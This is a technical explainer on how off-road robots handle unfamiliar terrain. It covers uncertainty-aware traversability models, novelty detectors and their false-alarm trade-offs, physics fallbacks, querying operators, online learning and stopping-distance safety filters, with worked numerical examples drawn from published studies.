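The evidence is proportional to the density from the flow. Suppose traction can be 0, 0.5 or 1, each with a prior count of 1, and the network predicts probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%:

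| Evidence | Counts | Average probabilities | Expected traction | Uncertainty in the chance of full traction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 10.7, 20.4, 68.9 | 10.7%, 20.4%, 68.9% | 0.79 | ±5 points |
| 1 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.7 | 27.5%, 30%, 42.5% | 0.58 | ±22 points |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33.3% each | 0.50 | ±24 points |

The last column shows one standard deviation. The average probabilities describe aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether a bush will stop the vehicle. The total of the counts describes epistemic uncertainty, so the robot can rely on the 69% estimate, which has a total of 100, but not on the 42.5% estimate, which has a total of 4.

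The average alone would not keep the robot away from unknown ground. With no evidence, expected traction is 0.5, which is better than on familiar ground known to have a traction of 0.3. The mud weight in the village study had the same problem. (PIETRA, a later system, replaces the equal prior counts with a prior based on physics.) *EVORA* therefore uses a separate confidence score:

confidence = (density − lowest training density) / (highest − lowest training density)

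The planner adds a penalty to cells whose confidence is below a threshold. A threshold of 0 flags only ground whose features are rarer than any in the training data, while a higher threshold also flags some of the training ground. The share of training ground flagged can be large because the score is not a percentile. If the flow worked with four independent, normally distributed features, a threshold of 0.75 would flag about 97% of the training ground.

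Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, use a related method without a flow. From DINOv3 image features, one small network predicts foot slip and four other effects of each step, along with both kinds of uncertainty:

epistemic variance = aleatoric variance / ν

Here ν acts as a count of observations. The network outputs ν directly, so on new ground ν can be wrong, like any other prediction. On held-out steps from the real robot, the 80% prediction intervals contained 71% to 85% of the measured values. These steps were on the same terrains as the training data, so they don't test the detector on new ground. Bricarello and colleagues leave that test to future work.

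### What does a detection score of 0.83 mean?

Researchers often score detectors by the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of unfamiliar cells the detector correctly flags against the share of familiar cells it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar cell gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. If three familiar cells score 1, 2 and 5, and three unfamiliar cells score 3, 6 and 7, the unfamiliar cell scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the area is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

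Cai and colleagues tested *EVORA*'s detector on computer-generated maps of dirt and vegetation. Ground counted as unfamiliar if its height or slope was absent from the training maps. They compared three ways of training the two networks:

| Training | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Together, with a loss that rewards well-supported predictions | 0.834 ± 0.07 |
| Together, with a standard loss | 0.802 ± 0.04 |
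| Separately, with a standard loss | 0.665 ± 0.14 |

Training the networks together made most of the difference. The gap between the first two rows is smaller than the variation between random starts.

The area covers all thresholds, but a robot has to use one. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar cells follow two bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.834 allows these choices:

| Unfamiliar cells caught | Familiar cells wrongly flagged |
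|---|---|
| 39% | 5% |
| 54% | 10% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 46% |

When most of the map is familiar, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 200 cells in a map of 10,000 are unfamiliar. At the first setting, the detector flags 78 unfamiliar cells and 490 familiar ones, so only 14% of the flagged cells are unfamiliar. At the last setting, it flags 180 unfamiliar cells and more than 4,500 familiar ones.

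### Avoiding flagged ground in two forests and with Spot

Cai and colleagues tested how much the detector helped navigation, using drives recorded in two forests. They trained *EVORA* on data from the first forest and had a simulated robot cross a map of the second. They chose two journeys through ground with new features and ran each ten times per threshold. A stricter threshold raised the success rate by up to 30%, but the robot took longer to reach the goal. At a threshold of 0.75, nearly every run succeeded. The benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary journeys, because the team picked these two to show the danger of unreliable predictions.

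They also found that treating flagged cells as having zero traction gave about the same success rate as adding a penalty for entering them, but the robot took longer. The likely reason is that the simulated paths become too short, which is also why extreme caution fails in this planner.

The outdoor test used Spot in an area with much taller vegetation than in its training data. The threshold was 0 and the planner's risk setting was α = 0.9. With the detector on, the robot made three round trips (six trials) without human intervention. With it off, the robot was more likely to get stuck, and people had to drive it to a place where it could find a route.

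Avoiding flagged ground also shortened the time to the goal in this trial, unlike in the forest simulation. Whether a detour takes more time than getting stuck depends on the site. Six trials is a small sample. A robot that needed help in 39% of trials would still complete six in a row without help about one time in 20.

### Performance at new sites and in new seasons

One of the few tests across sites comes from Schmid, Atha and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Traversability Prediction by Learning to Reconstruct Safe Terrain*. They trained networks to reconstruct images of ground that an off-road vehicle had driven over, at either the Arroyo Seco, a dry riverbed in California, or the Mojave Desert. Each site supplied 2,000 images from about 20 kilometres of driving. They then measured how well reconstruction error separated vegetation from bare ground. The ranges cover four versions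 of the network:

| Training site | Area under the ROC curve, Arroyo Seco | Area under the ROC curve, Mojave |
|---|---|---|
| Arroyo Seco | 0.82–0.83 | 0.54–0.60 |
| Mojave | 0.73–0.89 | 0.71–0.76 |

The networks trained in the riverbed were barely better than guessing in the desert. The desert-trained networks transferred well, and three of the four did better in the riverbed than the networks trained there. The riverbed test images came from a different season and camera than the riverbed training images, so a change of season alone did not make the detector fail. Shadows were a bigger problem, since the networks flagged about 60% of shadowed ground as high-risk.

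A robot at a new site also needs a new threshold. The best threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.106 for the riverbed and 0.436 for the desert. Schmid and colleagues chose these values using labelled images, which a robot at an unknown site would not have. Even with a suitable threshold, the best-scoring desert networks wrongly flagged about a third of the bare ground in the Mojave.

Newer detectors use large vision models pretrained on far more images than any one robot could collect. *Anomalies-by-Synthesis* (Jiang, Ancha and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator on off-road scenes and uses it to redraw each new photograph with only familiar content, so a car might become dirt. A pretrained model then extracts features from both images, and the system flags the areas where the features differ.

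They scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar pixels that the detector flags. Random guessing gives an area equal to the share of unfamiliar pixels in the data, so these figures are not comparable with the ROC areas above.

| Detector | RUGD | RELLIS-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing, with sharpened features | 0.709 | 0.568 |
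| Redrawing, without sharpening | 0.724 | 0.475 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.705 | 0.536 |
| Normalising flow | 0.616 | 0.541 |
| Mixture of normal distributions | 0.554 | 0.549 |

The version with sharpened features beat all three simpler detectors on both collections, but was only slightly ahead of nearest neighbour. It took about 18 seconds per image, or 1.8 seconds with a faster generator, in which time a vehicle moving at 4 metres per second travels about 7 metres. Jiang and colleagues counted vehicles, buildings and people as unfamiliar, and dirt and grass as familiar, so a detector could score well without being able to tell mud from dirt.

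*EVORA* has a related weakness. Its inputs include terrain classes from an image classifier, so the flow scores mud as familiar terrain if the classifier labels it as dirt. Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail when changes in light or season make a site look too different from the training data.

### Unfamiliar ground and dangerous ground

Bricarello and colleagues write, "Unfamiliarity and poor traversability are related but distinct." A newly paved road can be safe even if the training data contained nothing like it. Tall grass can be familiar and still hide a stump. Jia, Li and How (2025) mention partly buried roots as a small detail that matters to a vehicle in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*. If a detector classifies the surface as familiar, it gives no warning of hazards underneath.

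Some systems treat unfamiliar ground as impassable. *Wild Visual Navigation* trains its network to give a score of zero to ground unlike any the robot has walked on. Schreiber and Driggs-Campbell object that such methods can reject new ground that is passable. Sivaprakasam and colleagues add that a person must then drive the robot over every type of ground it should use.

*SALON* reduces the problem by comparing new ground with everything in its reference images, including things nobody drove over. Trees then count as familiar, so the detector no longer flags them, and a person has to click on one to give trees a high cost. Familiarity therefore depends on the comparison data, and a robot may have seen something thousands of times without learning what cost to assign it.

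A density detector can also miss terrain whose learned reward is uncertain. If every training route crossed the same ford, the detector would classify the ford as familiar, even though the demonstrations never determined its reward. The entropy of the distribution over reward weights could reveal this uncertainty. Density detectors work better for new combinations of terrain properties, such as soft, smooth ground when all the soft ground in training was rough, provided the features measure both softness and roughness.

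Some evidence suggests that flagged ground tends to be more difficult. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) compared flagged and unflagged stretches of wavy, stepped and spiked ground in simulation. On all three, its uncertainty signal separated high-error from low-error stretches better than variation in ground height did. However, the test flagged as many stretches as the course had terrain changes, a number that a robot in the field would not know.

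A robot can also predict failure instead of unfamiliarity. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes monitors that learn which camera images tend to lead to bad plans, and others that record how well the robot performed at each location. These monitors can catch familiar hazards, but they need examples of failure, which are hard to collect for a vehicle in deep mud.

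### How false alarms become detours and misses become risk

A false alarm in a single cell of a wide trail makes the robot swerve slightly, but one that spans the whole trail, such as a shadow, can force a long detour. *SALON* removes small isolated patches of flagged cells from its map, which prevents many swerves but can also erase a real obstacle only one cell wide.

If the detector misses a cell of unfamiliar terrain, that cell keeps its learned cost, which may be far too low, so the planner tends to route through it. Suppose a strip of mud one cell deep and ten cells wide crosses a trail, and the detector catches each cell with an independent probability of 80%. The detector then has an 89% chance of missing at least one cell, and the planner can send a robot one cell wide through that gap. For a wider robot, the detector would have to miss several adjacent cells, which is rare if misses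 are independent but common if part of the mud looks like trail.

Whether a flag justifies a detour depends on how often flagged ground is dangerous:

detour if chance of danger × cost of the accident > extra distance

Suppose a quarter of unfamiliar cells would trap the vehicle and familiar ground is safe. At the setting above where 14% of flagged cells are unfamiliar, a flagged cell then has a 3.5% chance of trapping the vehicle, so a 50-metre detour is worthwhile only if getting trapped is at least as bad as driving about 1,400 extra metres. It probably is for a vehicle that would need a tow. At the setting that catches 90% of unfamiliar cells, so many flags are false that this threshold rises to over 5,000 metres.

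## What can a robot do with unfamiliar terrain other than avoid it?

Avoiding unfamiliar ground can itself cause failures. In *PIETRA*, Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024) sent a 33-centimetre car across an indoor arena with artificial bushes and a skateboard ramp, neither of which had appeared in its ten minutes of training drives. One planner they tested, *EVORA*, steers around ground that its detector flags as unfamiliar. With this planner, the car took wide turns and left the arena in 3 of 20 runs.

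On unfamiliar terrain, a robot can rely on a physics model, ask a person, infer what the driver wanted, learn from new driving, or proceed while keeping enough room to stop. Each option replaces missing training data with an assumption, which can also be wrong in a new place.

### Falling back on physics

*PIETRA* keeps *EVORA*'s traction and familiarity networks but changes what the system predicts when there is little evidence. *EVORA* returns to equal probabilities for every traction value, while *PIETRA* returns to a simple physics model. In the car trial, the model was:

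traction on dirt = 1 − slope / 30°

traction in vegetation = 1 − height / 20 cm

Traction can't fall below 0 in either formula. The model applies them under each wheel, and it also predicts how far the car will tilt from the height of the ground under the wheels. The planner then uses a weighted average:

prediction = (n × learned prediction + m × physics prediction) / (n + m)

Here n is the evidence, which is high on familiar ground and near zero on unfamiliar ground, and m is a small constant such as 12.

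Suppose a car that trained on flat turf meets bushes 15 cm tall. The learned model predicts a traction of 0.9, because the bushes are green like the turf, and the physics model predicts 0.25. For simplicity, each model puts all its probability on that one value. The planner in the trial used α = 0.5, so it planned with the average of the lower half of the distribution:

| Evidence n | Weight of physics | Average traction | Traction used by the planner |
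|---|---|---|---|
| 1,188 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 36 | 25% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Once the physics model has half the weight, its prediction fills the whole lower half, so the planner does not use the learned value. If the learned model predicted less traction than the physics model, the planner would use only the learned value until the physics model had more than half the weight. A cautious planner therefore gives more influence to whichever model predicts less traction.

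With no evidence, *EVORA* predicts a traction of 0.5 for any vegetation, while *PIETRA* predicts 0.75 for plants 5 cm tall and 0.25 for plants 15 cm tall. *PIETRA* can therefore help a robot identify which unfamiliar ground is worth crossing. In the trial, the car with *PIETRA* drove over short bushes but took the ramp when the bushes were tall.

Cai and colleagues first measured prediction errors in simulation, with a 3.4-metre vehicle on rocky ground. They trained the networks only on the smoother half of the training ground and tested them on rougher maps. The error compares the predicted distribution of traction and tilt with the measured value, and is smaller when the prediction is closer.

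| Model | Error on familiar ground | Error on unfamiliar ground |
|---|---|---|
| *PIETRA* | 2.68 | 2.78 |
| Network trained to stay close to the physics model | 2.68 | 3.02 |
| Plain network | 2.74 | 3.08 |
| Physics model alone | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| *EVORA* | 2.72 | 3.35 |
| Equal probabilities everywhere | 4.34 | 4.35 |

*EVORA*'s error on unfamiliar ground is high partly because it is designed to avoid such ground instead of making predictions there. Most of *PIETRA*'s improvement over *EVORA* comes from gradually falling back on a physics model, which alone cuts the error from 3.35 to 2.87. Switching abruptly to the physics model below a density threshold gives a slightly higher error of 2.95. *PIETRA* also trains its network to stay close to the physics model, but this alone only reduces the error to 3.32.

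On unfamiliar ground, the plain network's average error is about the same as the physics model's, but its errors were largest on the roughest ground. In simulated navigation, even the better network in the second row of the table did worse than the physics model alone. This fits the earlier argument that planners favor ground that the model rates too favorably, so a few large errors matter more than the average.

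The car trial gave these results:

| Planner | Failures in 20 runs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| *PIETRA* | 1 | Drove off the ramp too early and tilted too far |
| *EVORA*, avoiding unfamiliar ground | 3 | Left the arena |
| Physics model alone | 4 | Two left the arena, two tilted too far on the ramp |

The physics model overestimated the grip of the flat concrete floor, which the learned model had measured, so physics alone did worse than the combination. These counts are too small to rank the planners, because a split as uneven as one to four would occur by chance about one time in three. The arena measured only 9.6 by 8 metres, so a wide turn that would only have added time in open country could end a run.

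*PIETRA* assumes its physics holds on the new ground. Mud breaks that assumption because it can be flat and still give little grip. In the trial, the software labelled every cell as dirt unless the camera detected green there. Both models would therefore have treated flat mud like the concrete floor and predicted good traction. The fallback helps with hazards caused by the shape of the ground, but it needs a new formula for each other kind of hazard.

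### Asking a person

The robot can ask a person, who may know things that its data can't show. In risk-averse batch active inverse reward design, which Liampas tested in 2023, the robot starts with a posterior over rewards, as in inverse reward design, and narrows it by asking questions. Each question offers a few candidate reward functions, and the person picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in a given environment. The robot then updates the posterior with Bayes' rule. It looks for the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most.

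The robot collects the environments it meets into batches and asks the same question about every environment in a batch. Until the answers arrive, a variance penalty keeps it cautious:

score of a cell = average reward − variance

Suppose grass has a known reward of −1 per cell, and mud is equally likely to be 0 or −4. Mud has an average of −2 and a variance of 4. Subtracting the variance from the average gives it a score of −6, so the robot will cross up to six cells of grass to avoid one of mud. If the person's answers show that mud is 0, its score rises to 0 and the detours stop. If they show that mud is −4, its score still rises, from −6 to −4, because the variance is gone. The robot then avoids mud less than before, even though the worse value was the true one.

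With a single environment, the robot came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. With batches of five environments, it needed 30 questions, or 15 if it moved to a new batch after each one. With batches of ten, it needed 10 questions. The variety of environments mattered more than the number of questions. Villin and colleagues found the same for demonstrations in their simulations.

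Liampas also tested new terrain by adding features absent from all earlier batches. The robot reached the best possible behaviour after about 40 answers. While the robot was still very uncertain, the variance penalty roughly halved the variance of its rewards.

The robot may do worse on real terrain than that result suggests, because a real operator's opinion of mud can't be inferred from their opinion of grass. The answers came in six batches of ten, so the last new features appeared only after 50 answers, yet the robot was already performing well after 40. This is probably because the true reward was one of a fixed set of candidates. Once answers about familiar features had identified it, the robot also had the correct weights for features it had never met.

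A program that knew the true reward gave all the answers. Without such a program, a person would have to watch the behaviour each candidate reward produces and judge which is best. Liampas tried to reduce this work by asking for one answer per batch of environments instead of one per environment, but the posterior then did not converge on any reward. The method also assumes the person can recognise good behaviour in the new place, but an operator looking at mud through a camera may not know how deep it is.

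Newer systems make the questions easier to answer. With *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025), an operator clicks on two patches of ground in an image and sets how strongly they prefer one to the other. The network then changes its cost map without retraining. *AnyTraverse* (Sahu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) labels the ground from text prompts and calls the operator only when it encounters new scenery or a class missing from the prompts.

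The robot also has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. At one detector setting in the previous section, only 14% of flagged cells were unfamiliar, so if the robot had asked about every flagged cell, about six in seven questions would have been unnecessary. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats the timing of requests as a separate decision problem. The robot earns reward for progress and for requests that help, and loses reward for needless alerts. It decides whether to ask based on its recent progress, its surroundings and the operator's expertise.

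A robot can also ask another robot for help. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a ground vehicle simulates 128 possible paths over the next four seconds and checks how many cross cells with an uncertain terrain class. If many do for long enough, and the terrain class affects the cost of the planned path, the vehicle can stop and request an aerial view, then update its map and plan again. Uncertain ground away from the route doesn't stop the vehicle. If the terrain has no known reward, neither an aerial view nor a closer look from the ground can supply one.

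### Inferring what the driver wanted

A robot might need fewer answers if it knew why the driver avoided certain things. *GIFT*, by Amin and colleagues, uses a language model to guess the reason. The model receives descriptions of demonstrations that a person preferred and of less preferred ones from the same scenes, such as the output of a shortest-path planner. It writes a short statement of how the two groups differ. In the earlier case of the robot that learned to avoid laptops, the statement is about keeping liquids away from electronics.

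When the robot meets a new object, the language model decides whether the object plays the same role as something from training. If so, the robot treats it as that training object. Otherwise it treats the object as irrelevant. In symbols:

reward of new path = R(f(new path))

The function f replaces each new object with its training counterpart, and R is the original learned reward, unchanged. The tests used a linear reward from maximum entropy IRL as R, the same kind that leaves mud with an arbitrary weight.

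Amin and colleagues tested *GIFT* on four simulated tabletop tasks with a robot arm and more than 50 new objects. For pairs of trajectories, they measured how often the learned reward gave the higher score to the one the person would prefer. *GIFT* beat the next-best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks, carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer. The other methods matched new objects to old ones by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or with a language model that was given no statement of intent. Matching by appearance or description often paired the wrong objects. For example, a toothbrush looks like a paintbrush and has a similar description, but modelling clay is the better match in a bag of art supplies. *GIFT* also chose suitable objects on a real arm in two of the tasks.

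Applied to driving, *GIFT* might infer that the driver was keeping to firm ground and then treat mud as brush. That would be much better than an arbitrary reward, but the tabletop tasks are a long way from this use:

- The tests supplied the name of every object. A vehicle would first have to recognise mud as mud, which is the step that fails when a classifier has no class for it.
- An object's name says most of what matters for packing a bag, whereas the word "mud" covers both a damp film on gravel and a bog.
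- Mud that inherits the cost of brush can never cost more than brush, even if it would swallow the vehicle.
- Ranking two trajectories is easier than planning, where the robot compares thousands of paths.

The remedy assumes that the language model has inferred the right intent at the right level of generality. Amin and colleagues found that this level can vary unpredictably. *GIFT* has no measure of confidence and can't decline to answer, so the planner treats a wrong match the same as a correct one. The researchers suggest having the system ask the user questions, which would combine this approach with the previous one.

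### Learning during deployment

New demonstrations remove the zero gradient that leaves mud's weight unchanged, provided the driver has a choice of routes. Suppose a driver takes a detour over 10 trail cells to avoid a short cut across 5 mud cells. The weight for trail is −0.2 and the weight for mud is still 0, so the model gives the detour a probability of only 12%. The expected number of mud cells is therefore 4.4, but the driver crossed none, so a training step of size 0.1 lowers the weight for mud to −0.44. This raises the detour's probability to 55%, and a second step raises it to 79%.

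One demonstration can therefore correct the order of two routes without showing how bad mud is. Any weight below −0.4 makes this detour the better route, and further training on the same example would keep pushing the weight down. To set a lower limit on the weight, the team needs an example where the driver crosses mud because the way round is too long.

The planner in *Learning Autonomy* (2025) learns driving preferences from only 5 to 10 minutes of human demonstration and works on terrain including mud, rock and water. It takes its features from labelled images, so it also depends on having a class for each terrain.

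A robot can also learn from its own driving, without an expert. Sivaprakasam and colleagues report that *SALON*, after seconds of experience, drove kilometre-scale courses about as well as systems trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data. *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments* (2025) applies the same idea to a 3D map of dense vegetation. As the robot makes contact, it updates its estimates of what it can push through.

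Other systems update their prediction of how the vehicle will move. The usual method, retraining a network on new data, can be too slow when the vehicle is moving fast. *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (2025) instead adapts its motion model as the data arrive, without retraining. *VertiAdaptor* (2026) does this for steep, broken ground, using both the height and the type of terrain. These methods help a vehicle follow its planned path through mud, but they don't determine whether the path should go there.

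Even a robot that learns quickly from experience has to drive onto new ground before it can start learning about it. Suppose a robot starts with a traction estimate of 0.5, weighted as 10 readings, and takes 10 readings a second. If mud gives a traction of 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.3 after one second and to 0.14 after nine. At an achieved speed of 1 metre per second, the robot is by then 9 metres into the mud. Learning this way works well in long grass, where a mistake only slows the robot a little, but poorly in a bog, where the robot could get stuck.

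Avoiding unfamiliar terrain can stop a robot from learning about it at all. *SALON* avoids such terrain while it learns, which protects the vehicle but gives it no readings from that terrain.

The opposite error is to treat everything the vehicle has touched as safe. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that learns from the vehicle's experience without human labels, and reports a continuous autonomous drive of 5.5 kilometres at an average of 27 kilometres per hour. The paper acknowledges that the method assumes the vehicle is always on ground it can cross. If the vehicle drives into mud and sinks, the method still counts the mud as an example of good ground.

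Failed runs are useful training data if they are handled separately from successful ones. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, trained indoor robots on recordings in which one sample in ten came from a run that ended in a collision. Training used these runs to lower the estimated value of dangerous situations, but the robots copied actions only from successful runs.

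| Training | Collision rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Collisions used only to estimate value | 10.9% |
| The same learning method, successful runs only | 12.3% |
| Imitation of successful runs | 13.1% |
| Successes and collisions mixed together | 14.8% |

The robot performed worse when collisions were added to the training data without being separated than when they were left out. However, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 2 to 4 percentage points. The robot was trained entirely on recorded data, and the hazards were walls and furniture. Collecting similar data for terrain would require getting a vehicle stuck.

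### Keeping room to stop

The last approach limits the harm a mistake can cause, without changing how the robot judges terrain. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) adds a filter between a four-legged robot's learned controller and its legs. Before each command, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot began to brake. If the robot would hit something before stopping, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps a safe stop possible.

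In the filter's model, the speed decays at a fixed rate a once braking starts. A robot moving at speed v then needs a distance of:

stopping distance = v / a

A robot moving at 1 metre per second, whose speed decays at a rate of 2 per second when it brakes, needs 0.5 metres to stop. If a wall is 0.4 metres ahead, the robot can no longer stop in time, but a filter that checks only the present moment might let it continue because it hasn't hit anything yet. *SAFTER* checks the clearance in 120 lidar directions at 20 future moments, or 2,400 clearances, and combines them into a single number that is never larger than the smallest clearance. One formula then gives the corrected command in about 2.5 milliseconds.

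The robot trained among cylindrical obstacles on five maps. Cinun and Hu then tested it in three stages. The first added more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas, the second narrowed the gaps, and the third changed the obstacles' sizes, added a square one and narrowed the gaps further. They also tested some of the controllers on two real courses, with 30 trials on each.

| Safety filter | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift | Real course 1 | Real course 2 |
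|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFTER* | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Same stopping check, slower solver | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | – | – |
| Checks the present moment only | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0% |

The stopping check accounts for most of the gain, since both filters that include it did far better than the others. *SAFTER* was not always the best, although the paper's summary of these results says it outperformed the baselines. Its successful routes were about as long as those with other filters but generally took more time than those with filters that check only the present.

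Training also rewarded the robot for needing few corrections from its filter. When Cinun and Hu removed that reward, success rose from 61.4% to 76.2% under the large shift but fell from 98.8% to 95.6% under the small one. Discouraging the robot from relying on its filter therefore seems to have lowered its success rate in very different surroundings.

An aircraft can't stop, so it needs a different kind of safety layer. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo et al., 2026) describes a controller that flies a small fixed-wing plane among obstacles using a depth camera. A learned policy suggests a path, and the controller samples many variations to look for one whose collision risk is acceptably low. A learned estimate of the remaining cost helps it avoid dead ends beyond its planning range of about one second.

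The policy had trained only with vertical cylinders. Polevoy and colleagues tested it in 100 simulated rooms of that kind, then added a horizontal bar to each room:

| Controller | Success in familiar rooms | Success with the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 81% | 46% |
| Mapping planner that penalises unseen space | 85% | 76% |
| Sampling controller guided by the learned policy | 90% | 76% |

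The sampling controller's performance dropped much less than that of the policy that guided it, because the controller checked each path against the latest camera data. It did no better than the mapping planner in the changed rooms, although its successful flights had about 30% lower cost. On the real aircraft, the controller succeeded in 8 of 10 rooms, while the policy and the mapping planner each succeeded in 4.

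The controller guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the collision risk is at most 10%, but only over the next second or so, not the whole flight. If the risk reached that limit in ten successive periods of that length, independently each time, the chance of at least one collision would be about 65%. In practice the risk is usually lower.

Polevoy and colleagues tested an earlier version of this safety layer on a small car. To give it a bad learned model, they trained the value estimate with the wrong distance between the axles, then drove the car in 20 obstacle courses. The layer kept the car from hitting anything, but the car got stuck in four courses, compared with one when the estimate was correct.

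Both the *SAFTER* tests and the aircraft tests changed the obstacles, not the ground. A lidar or depth camera can measure the distance to an object of any shape, so these layers work on obstacles missing from the training data. Flat mud doesn't register as an obstacle, so both systems would let a vehicle drive into it. Cinun and Hu leave uneven terrain to future work.

Braking also depends on the surface. If ice halved the robot's deceleration, the stopping distance in the example would double to 1 metre, and the filter would approve commands that end in a collision. In deep mud, stopping may trap the robot. A filter for soft ground would have to check whether the robot could still reverse out, which would require knowing the mud's traction before the robot drove into it.
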